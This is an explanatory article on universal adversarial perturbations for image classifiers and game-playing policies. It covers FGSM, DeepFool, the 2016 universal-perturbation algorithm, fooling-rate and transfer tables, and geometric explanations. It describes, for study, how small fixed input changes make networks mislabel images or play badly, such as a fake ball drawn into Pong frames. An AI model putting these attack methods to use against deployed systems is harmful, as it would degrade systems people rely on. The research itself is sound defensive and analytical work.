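# Universal adversarial perturbations: from image classifiers to policies that act over time

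## Classifiers, policies and small changes to their inputs

A universal adversarial perturbation is one small, fixed change that makes a neural network err on most of the inputs an attacker adds it to. *Universal adversarial perturbations* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues, 2016) showed that such changes exist for networks that label photographs. Researchers have since tried the idea on networks that play video games, find their way through buildings or move robot arms. These networks are built much like the ones that label photographs. Both kinds take in an array of numbers, often pixels, and in the simplest case put out one score for each possible label or action. The main difference is that an action can affect the inputs the network receives next.

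### Image classifiers and adversarial examples

An image classifier is a function from pixel values to scores, one per label, and it predicts the label with the highest score. Training adjusts the function's internal numbers, called weights, until the correct label scores highest for most of a large set of labelled images. An image can be treated as a point in a space with one dimension per pixel value. The classifier divides this space into regions, each with its own label, and the decision boundary is the surface where two regions meet and their labels tie for the highest score. *DeepFool* (2015), which introduced a method for finding a small change that moves an image across the boundary, defines a classifier's robustness at an image as the size of the smallest change that alters the label. This size is the distance from the image to the boundary.

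Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) discovered in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* that this distance is tiny, even for a clear photograph. They took a picture and a wrong label and searched for the smallest change that would produce that label. For every network and sample they studied, they found an altered picture that people could hardly tell from the original. They named these pictures adversarial examples. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, still defines the term in much the same way, as an input similar to the original that changes the model's prediction to suit the attacker. Researchers are still studying why adversarial examples occur, and *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) looks back on a decade of attacks, defences and attempted explanations.

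The direction of a change to an input matters far more than its size. Szegedy and colleagues worked partly with handwritten digits, on a pixel scale from 0 to 1. A typical change of about 0.06 per pixel, in the right direction, reduced the accuracy of small networks to 0%. Random noise with a standard deviation of 1 made the digits hardly readable, yet about half of them still got the correct label.

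Their other surprising finding was that perturbations transfer between models. Digits altered to fool one model also fooled others, including networks trained on entirely different examples. In one comparison, the second model misclassified between 2% and 87% of the altered digits, depending on the pair of models.

Szegedy and colleagues needed a slow search for each picture. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, replaced it with a single step, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM):

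$$\eta = \epsilon \,\operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_x J(\theta, x, y)\big)$$

Here x is the image, y its correct label and θ the weights. J is the cost, a number that rises as the prediction gets worse and that training reduces. The gradient ∇ₓJ gives, for each pixel value, how fast the cost would rise if that value increased slightly. Taking the sign keeps only the direction of each change. Multiplying by ε gives the perturbation η, which moves every pixel value by the same small amount in the direction that raises the cost.

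Such a small step can have a large effect because the changes to many pixels add up. This is easiest to see in a linear model, where the score is a weighted sum of n pixel values. If the weights have average magnitude m, the attack shifts the score by ε × m × n. The limit on each pixel, ε, is fixed, but the total effect grows with the number of pixels. The game-playing networks in *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies* (Huang, Papernot and colleagues, 2017) took in four grey images of 84 by 84 pixels at a time, or 28,224 values. In a linear model of that size, changing every value by one thousandth moves the score by about 28 times m. Random changes of the same size would mostly cancel out.

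Goodfellow and colleagues tried the method on a linear model that told handwritten 3s from 7s. With ε at 0.25, on the scale from 0 to 1, the error rate rose from 1.6% to 99%. That is a large perturbation, though people can still read the digits easily. This example already contains a universal perturbation, because the sign pattern depends only on the model's weights and on whether the digit is a 3 or a 7. The same pattern therefore works for every 3, and its negative works for every 7.

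Goodfellow and colleagues argued that deep networks, though not linear overall, are linear enough for the same arithmetic to apply. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested this and found that moving an image in the FGSM direction crosses significantly more bends in the network's function than moving it in a random direction, which counts against their explanation. FGSM still works, and much of the later research builds on it.

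### Budgets and pixel scales

*Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Through Adversarial Attacks and Training* (Schott, Delas and colleagues, 2024) describes two ways to pose the attacker's problem. The attacker can look for the smallest change that alters the output, as *DeepFool* does, or do as much damage as possible within a limit set in advance, as FGSM does. This limit is called the budget and is usually written ε. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues also used a fixed budget.

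The changes a budget allows depend on how one measures their size. The l-infinity norm is the largest change to any single pixel value, so an l-infinity budget of 10 lets every value move by up to 10. The l-2 norm is ordinary straight-line length, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. An l-2 budget allows larger changes to some pixels if the changes to others are smaller. For a visible patch, the limit is on area, so its pixels can take any value but the patch must be small. NIST gives the example of black and white stickers on road signs.

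A value of ε is hard to interpret without knowing the pixel scale. Image files commonly store each value as a whole number from 0 to 255, while many networks use a scale from 0 to 1, so converting from the first to the second means dividing by 255. A budget of 10 out of 255 is about 0.039, and 24 out of 255 is about 0.094. The smallest step such a file can record, 1 out of 255, is about 0.0039. Goodfellow and colleagues used an ε of 0.007, which they describe as the smallest step of an 8-bit image, to change the label that GoogLeNet, an image classifier, gave a photograph. Their figure is larger than 0.0039 because GoogLeNet converts pixels to its own scale.

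The l-2 norm is even harder to compare between experiments, because it grows with the number of pixels as well as with the scale of their values. Dividing it by the norm of the image makes the comparison easier. On a scale from 0 to 255, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues allowed perturbations of up to 10 in the l-infinity norm or 2,000 in the l-2 norm. Their images averaged about 250 and 50,000 in those norms, so both limits were roughly 4% of the average image norm.

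### What the attacker knows

In a white-box attack, the attacker can inspect the model under attack (the victim), including its weights and gradients. FGSM needs this access because it uses the gradient. In a black-box attack, the attacker cannot inspect the victim and may only be able to submit inputs and read the outputs. The attacker can still compute a perturbation on a surrogate, a model they can inspect, and rely on it transferring to the victim. NIST also recognises grey-box attacks, in which the attacker knows some things about the victim, such as the network's design, but not others, such as its weights. Many papers count these as black-box.

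An attacker using a universal perturbation needs a model only while computing the perturbation. After that, the attacker adds the same perturbation to every input, without computing any more gradients. A per-input method such as FGSM has to compute a new perturbation for each image.

### Policies, returns and critics

A policy is the function an agent uses to turn an observation into an action. OpenAI's *Part 1*, the opening chapter of a tutorial on reinforcement learning, compares a policy that chooses from a fixed list of actions to a classifier. Such a policy takes in an observation and outputs a score for each action. When the action is a set of continuous quantities, as with a robot's joints, the policy's network outputs either those quantities or the averages around which it randomly samples them.

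In the Atari game Pong, for example, the agent controls the right-hand paddle against a computer opponent. In Farama Foundation's *Pong*, a standard version for research, the screen is 210 by 160 pixels, each with three colour values from 0 to 255. There are six actions: do nothing, fire, move in either direction, and move in either direction while firing. An observation is the part of the situation that the agent receives. A single frame shows where the ball is but not where it is heading, so it helps to supply several recent frames together, as Huang and colleagues did with their stack of four.

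The reward is a number that the agent receives at each step. In Pong it is +1 for winning a point, −1 for losing one and 0 otherwise. An episode is one run of the task from start to finish. In Pong this is a game, which ends when one side reaches 21 points (8bitmp3, *Tutorial Policy Gradients Deep RL with Pong from Scratch*). The return is the total reward over the episode, so it ranges from −21 for a game lost without scoring to +21 for a game won without conceding a point. Many algorithms discount rewards, giving later ones less weight.

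Rewards in Pong are rare, and one may arrive many frames after the decisive mistake. A value function gives the return that the agent can expect from the current situation onwards if it follows its policy. It falls as soon as the ball is heading for a corner that the paddle can't reach, well before the point is lost. The Q-value is the expected return after a particular action. In some training methods, a second network, the critic, learns to estimate the value function alongside the policy.

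Reinforcement learning finds a policy by trial and error, changing the network to make actions that led to a higher return more likely. Imitation learning trains the network to predict an expert's actions in recorded demonstrations, much as a classifier is trained to predict labels. It doesn't need a reward or a critic.

Gradient-based attacks also work on policies, with one adjustment. Frames of Pong don't come with correct labels, so Huang and colleagues assumed that the trained policy already played well and used its highest-rated action as the label. They computed a new FGSM perturbation for each observation, on four Atari games and with three training algorithms. In many cases an ε of 0.001, on a scale from 0 to 1, cut the return by half or more. Rounding the image to 8 bits erases a change that small, so an attacker would have to write it directly into the network's input. They also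 tried limiting the sum of all the changes (the l-1 norm), which favours large changes to a few pixels. In Pong, the best such perturbation drew a fake ball below the real one, and the agent missed the shot.

Perturbations computed on a policy other than the one attacked did less damage, and even less when that policy was trained with a different algorithm, but in most games performance still dropped significantly. All of these perturbations were computed separately for each input, so the results show that policies are fragile but leave open whether one fixed perturbation would work across inputs.

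### Five senses of "universal"

For a photograph classifier, "universal" clearly means that the same change works on most pictures. For an agent, the word can mean several things, and an experiment that establishes one may not have tested the others.

| Universal across | What the attacker does with the one fixed change |
|---|---|
| Images | Adds it to many unrelated pictures |
| Frames of an episode | Adds it to every observation in a single run |
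| Episodes | Computes it from some runs and adds it in new ones |
| Tasks | Computes it on one task and adds it while the agent does another |
| Models | Computes it on one network and adds it to the inputs of another |

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues called their perturbations "doubly universal" because they worked across images and, to some extent, across models. If an attacker computes a new perturbation at the start of each game and then holds it fixed, that perturbation is universal only across frames. This is arguably a weaker achievement than it sounds, because successive frames of Pong differ by little more than the positions of a ball and two paddles, whereas a set of photographs may contain a thousand kinds of object. Universality across tasks is more demanding, because both the scene and the right action can differ.

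### When one error leads to the next

The label a classifier gives to one photograph does not affect which photograph comes next, so the fooling rate, the share of inputs whose predicted label changes, is a fair measure of the damage. An agent's action, however, changes what it observes next. If the paddle moves down when it should have moved up, the next frame shows the paddle in the wrong place, and the policy has to act from there.

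*A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) quantifies how much a policy's mistakes can compound. A policy that errs 1% of the time in the situations its expert teacher encountered would make half a mistake on average over 50 steps if its errors were independent. But one mistake can carry the agent into situations absent from the demonstrations, where it errs more often. The expected number of mistakes can then reach the error rate times the square of the number of steps, which is 25 here. This is a worst case, and it concerns the learner's own mistakes, without an attacker. The paper also shows that each mistake does only limited harm where good play can repair a wrong action within a few steps.

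A universal perturbation might ruin an episode by changing only a few actions, in which case the attacker could succeed with a much lower fooling rate than on photographs. Or most changed actions might not reduce the return at all, as when the paddle drifts the wrong way while the ball is at the far end of the screen. Unlike with photographs, a successful attack also changes which inputs come next. An attacker who computes the perturbation from undisturbed play uses the observations of an agent that is doing well, but once the attack starts to work, the agent will be in different situations. A fooling rate on recorded frames can't show whether the same perturbation still works in those situations or how much it reduces the return.

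## The 2016 experiment: one perturbation for most photographs

The linear model that told 3s from 7s had a universal perturbation because its gradient pointed the same way for every 3. In a deep network the gradient differs from photograph to photograph, so it was far from obvious that one small change could make the network misclassify most of them. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues looked for such a change.

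### The algorithm

The perturbation v has to meet two constraints:

$$\|v\|_p \le \xi \qquad \text{and} \qquad \mathbb{P}_{x \sim \mu}\big(\hat{k}(x+v) \neq \hat{k}(x)\big) \ge 1-\delta$$

The first constraint limits the size of v, measured in the chosen norm, to at most the budget ξ. In the second, x is a random photograph from the distribution of natural images, μ, and k̂(x) is the network's label for it. Adding v must change this label with probability at least 1 − δ, so a δ of 0.2 requires a fooling rate of at least 80%. Neither constraint depends on the correct label, and the new label can be anything.

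To find such a v, the algorithm adds up small pushes, each of which moves one photograph just over the decision boundary. The pushes come from *DeepFool*, an earlier method by three of the same four researchers. In a linear classifier with two labels, the sign of the score f(x) = w·x + b decides the label, and the boundary is the flat surface where f(x) = 0. The shortest path from x to the boundary meets it at right angles:

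$$r = -\frac{f(x)}{\|w\|_2^2}\,w$$

For example, if w is (3, 4) and f(x) is 10, the push r is (−1.2, −1.6), which has a length of 2. With more than two labels, a boundary separates the current label from each of the others. The method calculates the distance to each boundary and pushes x toward the nearest.

The boundaries of a deep network are curved, but DeepFool treats the network as linear around the current point, with gradients in place of the weights. It takes the step that would reach the boundary if the network were linear, then recalculates from each new point until the label changes. The steps often end on the boundary itself, so the method makes the total push 2% longer to cross it. The result isn't guaranteed to be the smallest possible push, but it averaged only 0.19% of the image's l-2 norm for GoogLeNet and 0.27% for CaffeNet, another image classifier. FGSM needed a push more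 than ten times as large to fool 90% of the images.

The universal algorithm starts with v at zero and a sample of photographs, X. It adds v to the first photograph and checks whether the label has changed. If so, it moves on to the next photograph. If not, DeepFool starts from the perturbed photograph and finds the smallest extra push that changes the label:

$$\Delta v_i = \arg\min_r \|r\|_2 \quad \text{such that} \quad \hat{k}(x_i + v + r) \neq \hat{k}(x_i)$$

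The algorithm adds this push to v. If the sum exceeds the budget, the algorithm replaces it with the nearest perturbation within the budget, a step called projection. For an l-infinity budget of 10, any value above 10 becomes 10 and any value below −10 becomes −10. For an l-2 budget, the algorithm scales every value down by the same factor. It goes through X repeatedly and stops once the fooling rate on X reaches the target.

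*Combining Universal Adversarial Perturbations* (Kühne and Tödtli, 2020) points out that the projection can undo earlier successes. A push that suits one photograph may also spoil the effect on another. Because the pushes may cancel out instead of adding up, only an experiment could show whether the algorithm works. The algorithm looks for any universal perturbation within the budget, not the smallest one. DeepFool took about 0.8 seconds per photograph for GoogLeNet on a graphics card of the time. At that speed, one pass through 10,000 photographs takes a little over two hours at most.

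### Fooling rates on six networks

The photographs came from ImageNet, a collection of pictures in 1,000 classes. X contained 10,000 of its training images, about ten per class. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues tested the perturbations on the 50,000 images of the validation set, which they had not used to compute them. They attacked six convolutional networks, the standard design for image recognition at the time: CaffeNet, VGG-F, VGG-16, VGG-19, GoogLeNet and ResNet-152. CaffeNet and VGG-F were fairly shallow. The numbers in the names of VGG-16, VGG-19 and ResNet-152 give their depth in layers.

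All of these attacks were white-box. The researchers computed a separate perturbation for each network under each of two budgets, 10 in the l-infinity norm and 2,000 in the l-2 norm, on the pixel scale from 0 to 255. The fooling rates, in per cent, were:

| Network | l-infinity, images in X | l-infinity, new images | l-2, images in X | l-2, new images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-F | 93.8 | 93.7 | 85.9 | 87.0 |
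| CaffeNet | 93.1 | 93.3 | 85.4 | 85.6 |
| ResNet-152 | 85.4 | 84.0 | 89.7 | 88.5 |
| GoogLeNet | 80.8 | 78.9 | 82.9 | 82.0 |
| VGG-16 | 78.5 | 78.3 | 90.7 | 90.3 |
| VGG-19 | 77.8 | 77.8 | 86.9 | 84.5 |

With the l-infinity budget, the perturbations changed between 77.8% and 93.7% of the labels on new images. Random noise with an l-2 norm of 2,000 changed only 10% of CaffeNet's labels, while the universal perturbation of the same size changed about 85%.

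The fooling rates on new images were at most 2.4 percentage points below those on the images in X, so the perturbations hardly depended on the particular sample. The ranking of the networks changed with the type of budget, though. VGG-16 was one of the hardest to fool under the l-infinity budget and the easiest under the l-2 budget.

A single perturbation for every photograph has to be larger than one made for an individual photograph. The l-2 budget is about 4% of the average image norm. That is roughly 15 times what DeepFool needed per photograph on CaffeNet and 21 times on GoogLeNet. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues still describe the perturbations as almost imperceptible, but they support this with example pictures, including a few from a mobile phone, rather than a test with viewers.

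Even with only 500 images in X, fewer than one per class, the perturbation for GoogLeNet changed the labels of more than 30% of the validation images. It must therefore have worked on many photographs from classes that were missing from X.

Later results suggest that this figure was low more because of the algorithm than because of the shortage of images. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Generalization of Universal Adversarial Perturbation via Dynamic Maximin Optimization*, reran the 2016 method with 500 images and reached only 15.9% on GoogLeNet. Their method reached 88.1% with the same number of images and the same budget. Ye, Cheng and Huang (2022), in *FG-UAP*, reached 87.9% with only 32 images, which they also rotated and flipped.

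### Changed labels and new errors

The fooling rate counts every changed label, whether or not the original label was correct, so a rate of 78.9% doesn't mean that accuracy fell by 78.9 percentage points. A photograph that was already mislabelled counts as fooled if the perturbation changes its label to another wrong one, or even to the right one. *DeepFool* reports that GoogLeNet mislabelled 31.3% of the clean validation images and CaffeNet 42.6%.

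If both experiments used the same versions of the networks, these figures give a range for the share of images with new errors. The perturbation changed GoogLeNet's label on 78.9% of the images. GoogLeNet had already mislabelled 31.3%, so even if all of those labels changed, at least 47.6% of the images went from a correct label to a wrong one. At most 68.7% did, because that is the share GoogLeNet had labelled correctly. For CaffeNet, the same calculation gives between 50.7% and 57.4%. A single perturbation thus caused new errors on about half of the photographs or more, which is a large effect but clearly smaller than the fooling rates.

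The fooling rate also weights every change equally, so a switch between two similar dog breeds counts as much as a switch from a dog to a piece of furniture. But it doesn't require correct labels. This makes it easy to apply to policies, because one can count how often the chosen action changes without knowing which action was best.

### Transfer between networks

To see whether the perturbations would work on networks other than the ones they were made for, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues added each l-infinity perturbation to the inputs of the other five. In this table of fooling rates, in per cent, the rows give the network used to compute the perturbation and the columns give the victim:

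| Computed on | VGG-16 | VGG-19 | VGG-F | CaffeNet | GoogLeNet | ResNet-152 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 78.3 | 73.1 | 63.4 | 55.8 | 56.5 | 63.4 |
| VGG-19 | 73.5 | 77.8 | 64.0 | 57.2 | 53.6 | 58.0 |
| VGG-F | 42.1 | 42.1 | 93.7 | 71.8 | 48.4 | 47.4 |
| CaffeNet | 39.9 | 39.9 | 74.0 | 93.3 | 47.7 | 48.0 |
| GoogLeNet | 39.2 | 39.8 | 46.2 | 43.8 | 78.9 | 45.5 |
| ResNet-152 | 47.0 | 45.5 | 46.3 | 46.3 | 50.5 | 84.0 |

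The paper highlights VGG-19, whose perturbation changed more than 53% of the labels on every other network. VGG-16's perturbation changed at least 55.8%. GoogLeNet's changed fewer than half of the labels on each of the other networks, and only 39.2% on VGG-16, the lowest figure in the table. Of the 30 combinations of two different networks, 13 have a fooling rate above 50%, and ten of those use a perturbation from VGG-16 or VGG-19. An attacker who can't inspect the target network therefore depends heavily on which network they use to compute the perturbation.

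Transfer can also be much stronger in one direction than in the other. VGG-16's perturbation changed 56.5% of GoogLeNet's labels, but GoogLeNet's perturbation changed only 39.2% of VGG-16's labels. The highest transfer rates, all above 70%, were between networks of similar design: VGG-16 with VGG-19, and CaffeNet with VGG-F. All six networks were trained on ImageNet, so the experiment doesn't show how well the perturbations would transfer to a network trained on different photographs.

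### Later attempts to reproduce the results

Kühne and Tödtli repeated the experiment with 10,000 training images and the same l-infinity budget. They had to work out several settings for themselves, since the original paper didn't specify which trained weights it had used for the networks. Another open setting was the number of class boundaries that DeepFool considers for each photograph. Considering more of them generally raised the fooling rate, but they didn't have enough computing power for all 1,000. Zhang and colleagues reran the algorithm too, as a comparison for their own newer method. The fooling rates on new images, in per cent, were:

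| Network | 2016 paper | Kühne and Tödtli, rerun | Zhang and colleagues, rerun | Zhang and colleagues, newer method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-F | 93.7 | 90 | – | – |
| VGG-16 | 78.3 | 59 | 75.4 | 98.4 |
| VGG-19 | 77.8 | 54 | 74.8 | 97.8 |
| GoogLeNet | 78.9 | 82 | 55.0 | 93.3 |
| ResNet-152 | 84.0 | 73 | 57.4 | 92.9 |

Both reruns confirm the main finding, since one perturbation changed more than half of the labels on every network. But all the rates except one are lower than in the original paper, and the reruns differ from each other by more than 20 percentage points on VGG-19 and GoogLeNet. The exact rates evidently depend a lot on implementation details.

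Transfer was weaker as well. In Kühne and Tödtli's rerun, GoogLeNet's perturbation changed only 16% of the labels on VGG-16, VGG-19 and ResNet-152. VGG-19's perturbation, which the original paper had highlighted, changed 33% of ResNet-152's labels, compared with 58% in the original paper. Zhang and colleagues' rerun gave 30.5% for the same pair.

Kühne and Tödtli also tried to improve transfer by computing one perturbation on two networks, GoogLeNet and VGG-16, alternating between them with each photograph. This perturbation changed 41% of the labels on ResNet-152, compared with 38% for one computed on VGG-16 alone and 16% for one computed on GoogLeNet alone. They didn't repeat the runs to measure how much the figures vary, so the gain over VGG-16 alone may be due to chance. Taking a weighted average of two finished perturbations didn't improve transfer.

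Each of these rates measures only how many labels one algorithm's perturbation changed, and a better algorithm may change more. With the same budget, the newer method changed between 92.9% and 98.4% of the labels on the four networks in the table. Its perturbation for VGG-19 also changed between 49.8% and 95.5% of the labels on the other networks in that study. The 2016 figures therefore probably understate how vulnerable the networks were, even though the reruns fell short of them.

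### Dominant labels

The algorithm only requires each photograph's label to change, but photographs of very different things ended up with the same few labels. In the paper's 12 examples for GoogLeNet, the network labelled two perturbed photographs "Indian elephant", two "African grey" (a parrot) and two "macaw".

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues drew a graph of how the perturbation changed labels across the validation set, with one point per label. An arrow from one label to another means that the classifier gave most perturbed images of the first class the second label. The graph split into separate clusters, and the arrows in each cluster led mostly to a single label, which the researchers called dominant. One cluster consists largely of household objects, such as pillow, microwave, television and wardrobe. Another includes Arctic fox, leopard, digital clock and space shuttle.

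*Universal adversarial perturbations* hypothesizes, without testing the idea, that dominant labels occupy large regions of the space of images, which would make them easy to reach from many starting images.

Later papers measured how concentrated the labels become. With the 2016 perturbation for VGG-F, 173 of the 1,000 labels made up 95% of the predictions, according to *NAG* (2017). Without a perturbation, each label would account for about 0.1% of predictions, so 95% would take about 950 labels. With the perturbations of Ye and colleagues, a single label accounted for 93% of predictions on VGG-16 and on VGG-19, but only 35% on AlexNet, a network similar to CaffeNet. On all nine networks they tested, the most common label was also the one the network gave to the perturbation alone.

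### Many perturbations for one network

The order of the photographs in X affects the resulting perturbation. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues shuffled X to compute five perturbations for GoogLeNet, and all five met the two constraints. They look alike, but as vectors they are nearly perpendicular. The normalised inner product of any two, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones, never exceeded 0.1. The researchers think such perturbations exist partly because the decision boundaries around different photographs are similar, which they examined separately.

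It is hard to train a network to resist universal perturbations because there are so many of them. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues tried this with VGG-F. They computed ten perturbations and trained the network for five more epochs, or passes through the training images. Each image had a 50% chance of carrying one of the ten, at just enough strength to change its label. They then computed a new perturbation for the retrained network, as an attacker would. The fooling rate fell from 93.7% to 76.2%, and the network made slightly more errors on clean images.

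They repeated the procedure with ten new perturbations for the retrained network, and the fooling rate went back up to 80.0%. A third round gave 79%, according to a conference poster by Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues. The poster attributes the failure to the diversity of universal perturbations, since a network trained on some of them is still vulnerable to others. Zhang, Benz and colleagues (2021), in *A Survey on Universal Adversarial Attack*, likewise argue that training on a fixed set of perturbations can be expected to protect a network only against that set. Some later defences therefore keep updating the perturbation while the network trains.

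## Why one perturbation works on many images

Universal perturbations are less surprising in a linear classifier than in a deep network. The score for label k is w_k·x + b_k, where x is the image. Adding a fixed perturbation v changes that score by w_k·v, which is the same for every image.

### What a linear classifier allows

The earlier two-label classifier has weights (3, 4) and labels each image by the sign of its score. The perturbation (−1.2, −1.6) lowers every image's score by 10. A score of 4 drops to −6, which changes the image's label, while a score of −2 drops to −12, which doesn't. A larger perturbation in the same direction changes the labels of more positive images but never of negative ones, and a perturbation in the opposite direction can change only the labels of negative images. If the two labels are equally common, a fixed perturbation therefore changes the labels of at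 most half the images.

With more labels, the ceiling is higher. Whatever v is, some label's score rises at least as much as every other label's, so images that already have that label keep it. If the classifier gives each of K labels to an equal share of images, the highest possible fooling rate is

$$\frac{K-1}{K}$$

and a large enough push into a single label can reach it. This is 50% for two labels, 90% for ten and 99.9% for the 1,000 labels of ImageNet. The fooling rates from 2016, which went up to 93.7%, are therefore possible even for a linear classifier, and so are dominant labels.

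The size of the perturbations is harder to explain. To change an image's label, v has to raise another label's score above the current label's, and in a deep network the change to the input that does this varies from image to image. In their survey, Zhang and colleagues sort the proposed explanations into those based on the geometry of the decision boundary and those based on features, the patterns that a network responds to. In 2021 they considered this research "still in its infancy".

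### A shared subspace

The direction of the shortest path from an image to the decision boundary, called the normal, shows how the boundary is oriented there. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues computed normals for CaffeNet around many validation images, scaled them to the same length and put them in a matrix. The matrix's singular values show how many independent directions are needed to describe the normals. For a linear classifier with two labels, only one singular value is above zero, because all the normals lie along one line. The singular values decline slowly for random directions but declined quickly for CaffeNet, so most of its normals lie near a subspace with far fewer dimensions than an image has pixel values.

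The researchers suspected that this subspace was part of the reason why universal perturbations exist. To test this, they drew a random vector from the subspace spanned by the 100 strongest directions and added it to images they had not used to find those directions. All the perturbations in this comparison had an l-2 norm of 2,000, on the scale from 0 to 255:

| Perturbation for CaffeNet | Fooling rate |
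|---|---|
| Random vector from the whole space | 10% |
| Random vector from the 100-dimensional subspace | 38% |
| Perturbation from the 2016 algorithm | 85% |

Random noise would need a norm of about 20,000 to fool the classifier on most images. The subspace matters, but it accounts for less than half of the algorithm's fooling rate. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues attribute the rest to the algorithm's search for the best direction within the subspace. The comparison doesn't show whether the best direction is in the subspace.

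Recent work also finds that adversarial perturbations have few effective dimensions. *Adversarial Training Without Input Gradients via Low-Rank Householder Expansions* (2026) derives a subspace from the network's structure around each input. Removing the part of the perturbations inside this subspace cut their success rate from 28.01% to 9.20%, while removing the part inside a random subspace of the same size cut it only to 25.42%. Each input had its own subspace, so this doesn't show that different images share one. *Low Rank Adaptation for Adversarial Perturbation* (2026) reports that a low-dimensional subspace carries over between models, probably because networks trained on natural images learn similar low-level features.

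### Flat and curved boundaries

Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2017), in *Analysis of universal adversarial perturbations*, asked how small a universal perturbation could be if the boundary near each image were flat. Suppose that every image is at distance 1 from the boundary and that all the normals lie in a subspace of m dimensions. They proved that there is then a vector v, with an l-2 norm of at most

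$$\frac{\sqrt{e\,m}}{\delta},$$

such that adding or subtracting v changes the label of at least a share 1 − δ of the images. Here e is about 2.718. The norm grows with the square root of m, whereas for random noise it grows with the square root of the number of pixel values, which is usually much larger.

For a linear classifier with K labels, m is K − 1. For deep networks, the researchers report that m is typically larger than the number of labels. With m at 1,000 and δ at 0.2, the theorem guarantees a perturbation about 260 times as long as the distance to the boundary. The 2016 perturbation for CaffeNet was only about 15 times as long as the average DeepFool push. The two figures are consistent because the theorem gives an upper limit, but flat boundaries don't explain most of the networks' vulnerability. The theorem also lets the sign of v depend on the image, so a fixed vector might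 fool only half as many images.

*The Double-Edged Sword of Implicit Bias* (2023) proves a related result for two-layer networks. Under its assumptions, training leads to networks that a single perturbation can fool, again with a sign that depends on the input. The same perturbation works on every network that training might reach, so the theorem also predicts transfer between those networks.

Curvature removes the need to switch signs. Imagine an image at distance 1 from the boundary and a perturbation that moves it sideways, parallel to the boundary. If the boundary is flat, the image never reaches it. If the boundary bends around the image in a circle with a radius of 50, the image crosses it after moving about 10 units to either side. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues call a boundary that bends toward the image positively curved. They proved that if many images share a subspace of m dimensions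 in which most directions have a curvature of at least κ, there is a universal perturbation with a norm of at most

$$\frac{1}{\kappa}\sqrt{\frac{2\ln(2/\delta)}{m}} + \frac{1}{\sqrt{\kappa}}.$$

A circle with a radius of 50 has κ = 0.02. With this κ, m = 100 and δ = 0.2, the limit is about 18 times the distance to the boundary. The perturbation changes the labels of a fraction 1 − δ of the images, minus an allowance for directions in the subspace that aren't curved enough.

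The theorem predicts that random vectors from the curved subspace will work as universal perturbations. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues tested this on LeNet, a small network, using CIFAR-10, a dataset of small images in ten classes. They used 100 training images to find the directions with the highest average curvature. Random vectors from this subspace fooled the network on nearly 85% of new images, about the same rate as the 2016 algorithm achieved with at least 2,000 training images. Vectors from the subspace of normals did worse. They also found that the 2016 algorithm's perturbations for CaffeNet lie along directions where the boundary has strong positive curvature, although the algorithm doesn't search for curvature. The boundary was nearly flat along random directions.

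Curvature also implies that v and −v should push images into the same class, which a linear model with two labels does not. Jetley, Lord and Torr (2018), in *With Friends Like These, Who Needs Adversaries?*, checked this by finding the curved directions associated with each class and moving images along them. Moving far enough either way along the most positively curved directions pushed more and more images into the associated class. For instance, adding or subtracting a faint pattern of diamond stripes changed the label of a deer image to "frog". Negatively curved directions pushed images out of the class, and flat directions had almost no effect. They suggest that networks learn to ignore the sign because contrast often reverses in nature. For example, a bird against a blue sky can be white or black.

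Curvature may not be the whole cause, however. The review *Optimism in the Face of Adversity* (2020) points out that how easily a perturbation fools a classifier depends on the distance to the boundary, and a curved boundary isn't necessarily closer than a flat one. In neural networks, curved directions and vulnerable directions seem merely to be correlated.

Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026), in *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*, developed a new way of measuring curvature, which they say corrects errors in earlier estimates, and applied it to ResNets trained on CIFAR-10. At every point they measured, the boundary curved toward the image in some directions and away from it in others, and for normally trained networks the average curvature tended to be negative. This was also true within subspaces made up of the most vulnerable directions, which were more strongly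 curved than random subspaces. These results make it hard to argue that vulnerable directions are positively curved in general. The 2017 theorem could still apply, because it needs only some shared directions with positive curvature. The results don't settle whether images share such directions, because Paiton and colleagues found the vulnerable directions separately for each image.

### Stretching an early layer

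A network processes an image in layers, each of which takes the output of the one before. A perturbation that greatly changes the output of an early layer may therefore disrupt everything after it. Khrulkov and Oseledets (2017), in *Art of singular vectors and universal adversarial perturbations*, used this idea to compute universal perturbations without considering the decision boundary at all. For a small perturbation v, the change in the output of layer i is roughly J_i(x)v. The Jacobian J_i(x) is a matrix that contains the rate at which each output changes with each pixel value. They looked for the v that causes the largest total change over a sample of images:

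$$\max_v \sum_j \|J_i(x_j)\,v\|_q^q \quad \text{such that} \quad \|v\|_\infty = 10$$

The exponent q, mostly set to 10, controls how much weight the largest changes receive. The solution is a generalised singular vector of the stacked Jacobians, and its singular value measures how strongly the layer stretches that vector.

If a few images are enough to find a direction that the layer stretches for most images, a perturbation computed from them should also work on new images. The best perturbations computed from 64 images fooled VGG-19 on 60% of the ImageNet validation set, VGG-16 on 52% and ResNet-50 on 44%. With 16 images, the rate on VGG-19 was still 56%. In the same study, the 2016 algorithm reached only about 20% with 128 images.

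One would also expect a larger singular value to mean a higher fooling rate, but the results for individual layers don't support this:

| Layer | VGG-16, singular value | VGG-16, fooling rate | VGG-19, singular value | VGG-19, fooling rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| End of block 2 | 1,166 | 52% | 785 | 60% |
| Block 3, first layer | 2,200 | 39% | 1,275 | 33% |
| Block 3, second layer | 3,147 | 50% | 1,601 | 50% |
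| Block 3, third layer | 6,283 | 50% | 3,064 | 52% |

In both networks, the layer with the smallest singular value in the table gave the best perturbation. Khrulkov and Oseledets suggest that singular values predict fooling rates better across networks than across layers, since ResNet-50 had much smaller singular values and was harder to fool. They also say that VGG-19's singular values are generally larger than VGG-16's, which would match VGG-19's higher fooling rate, but in these four layers they are smaller.

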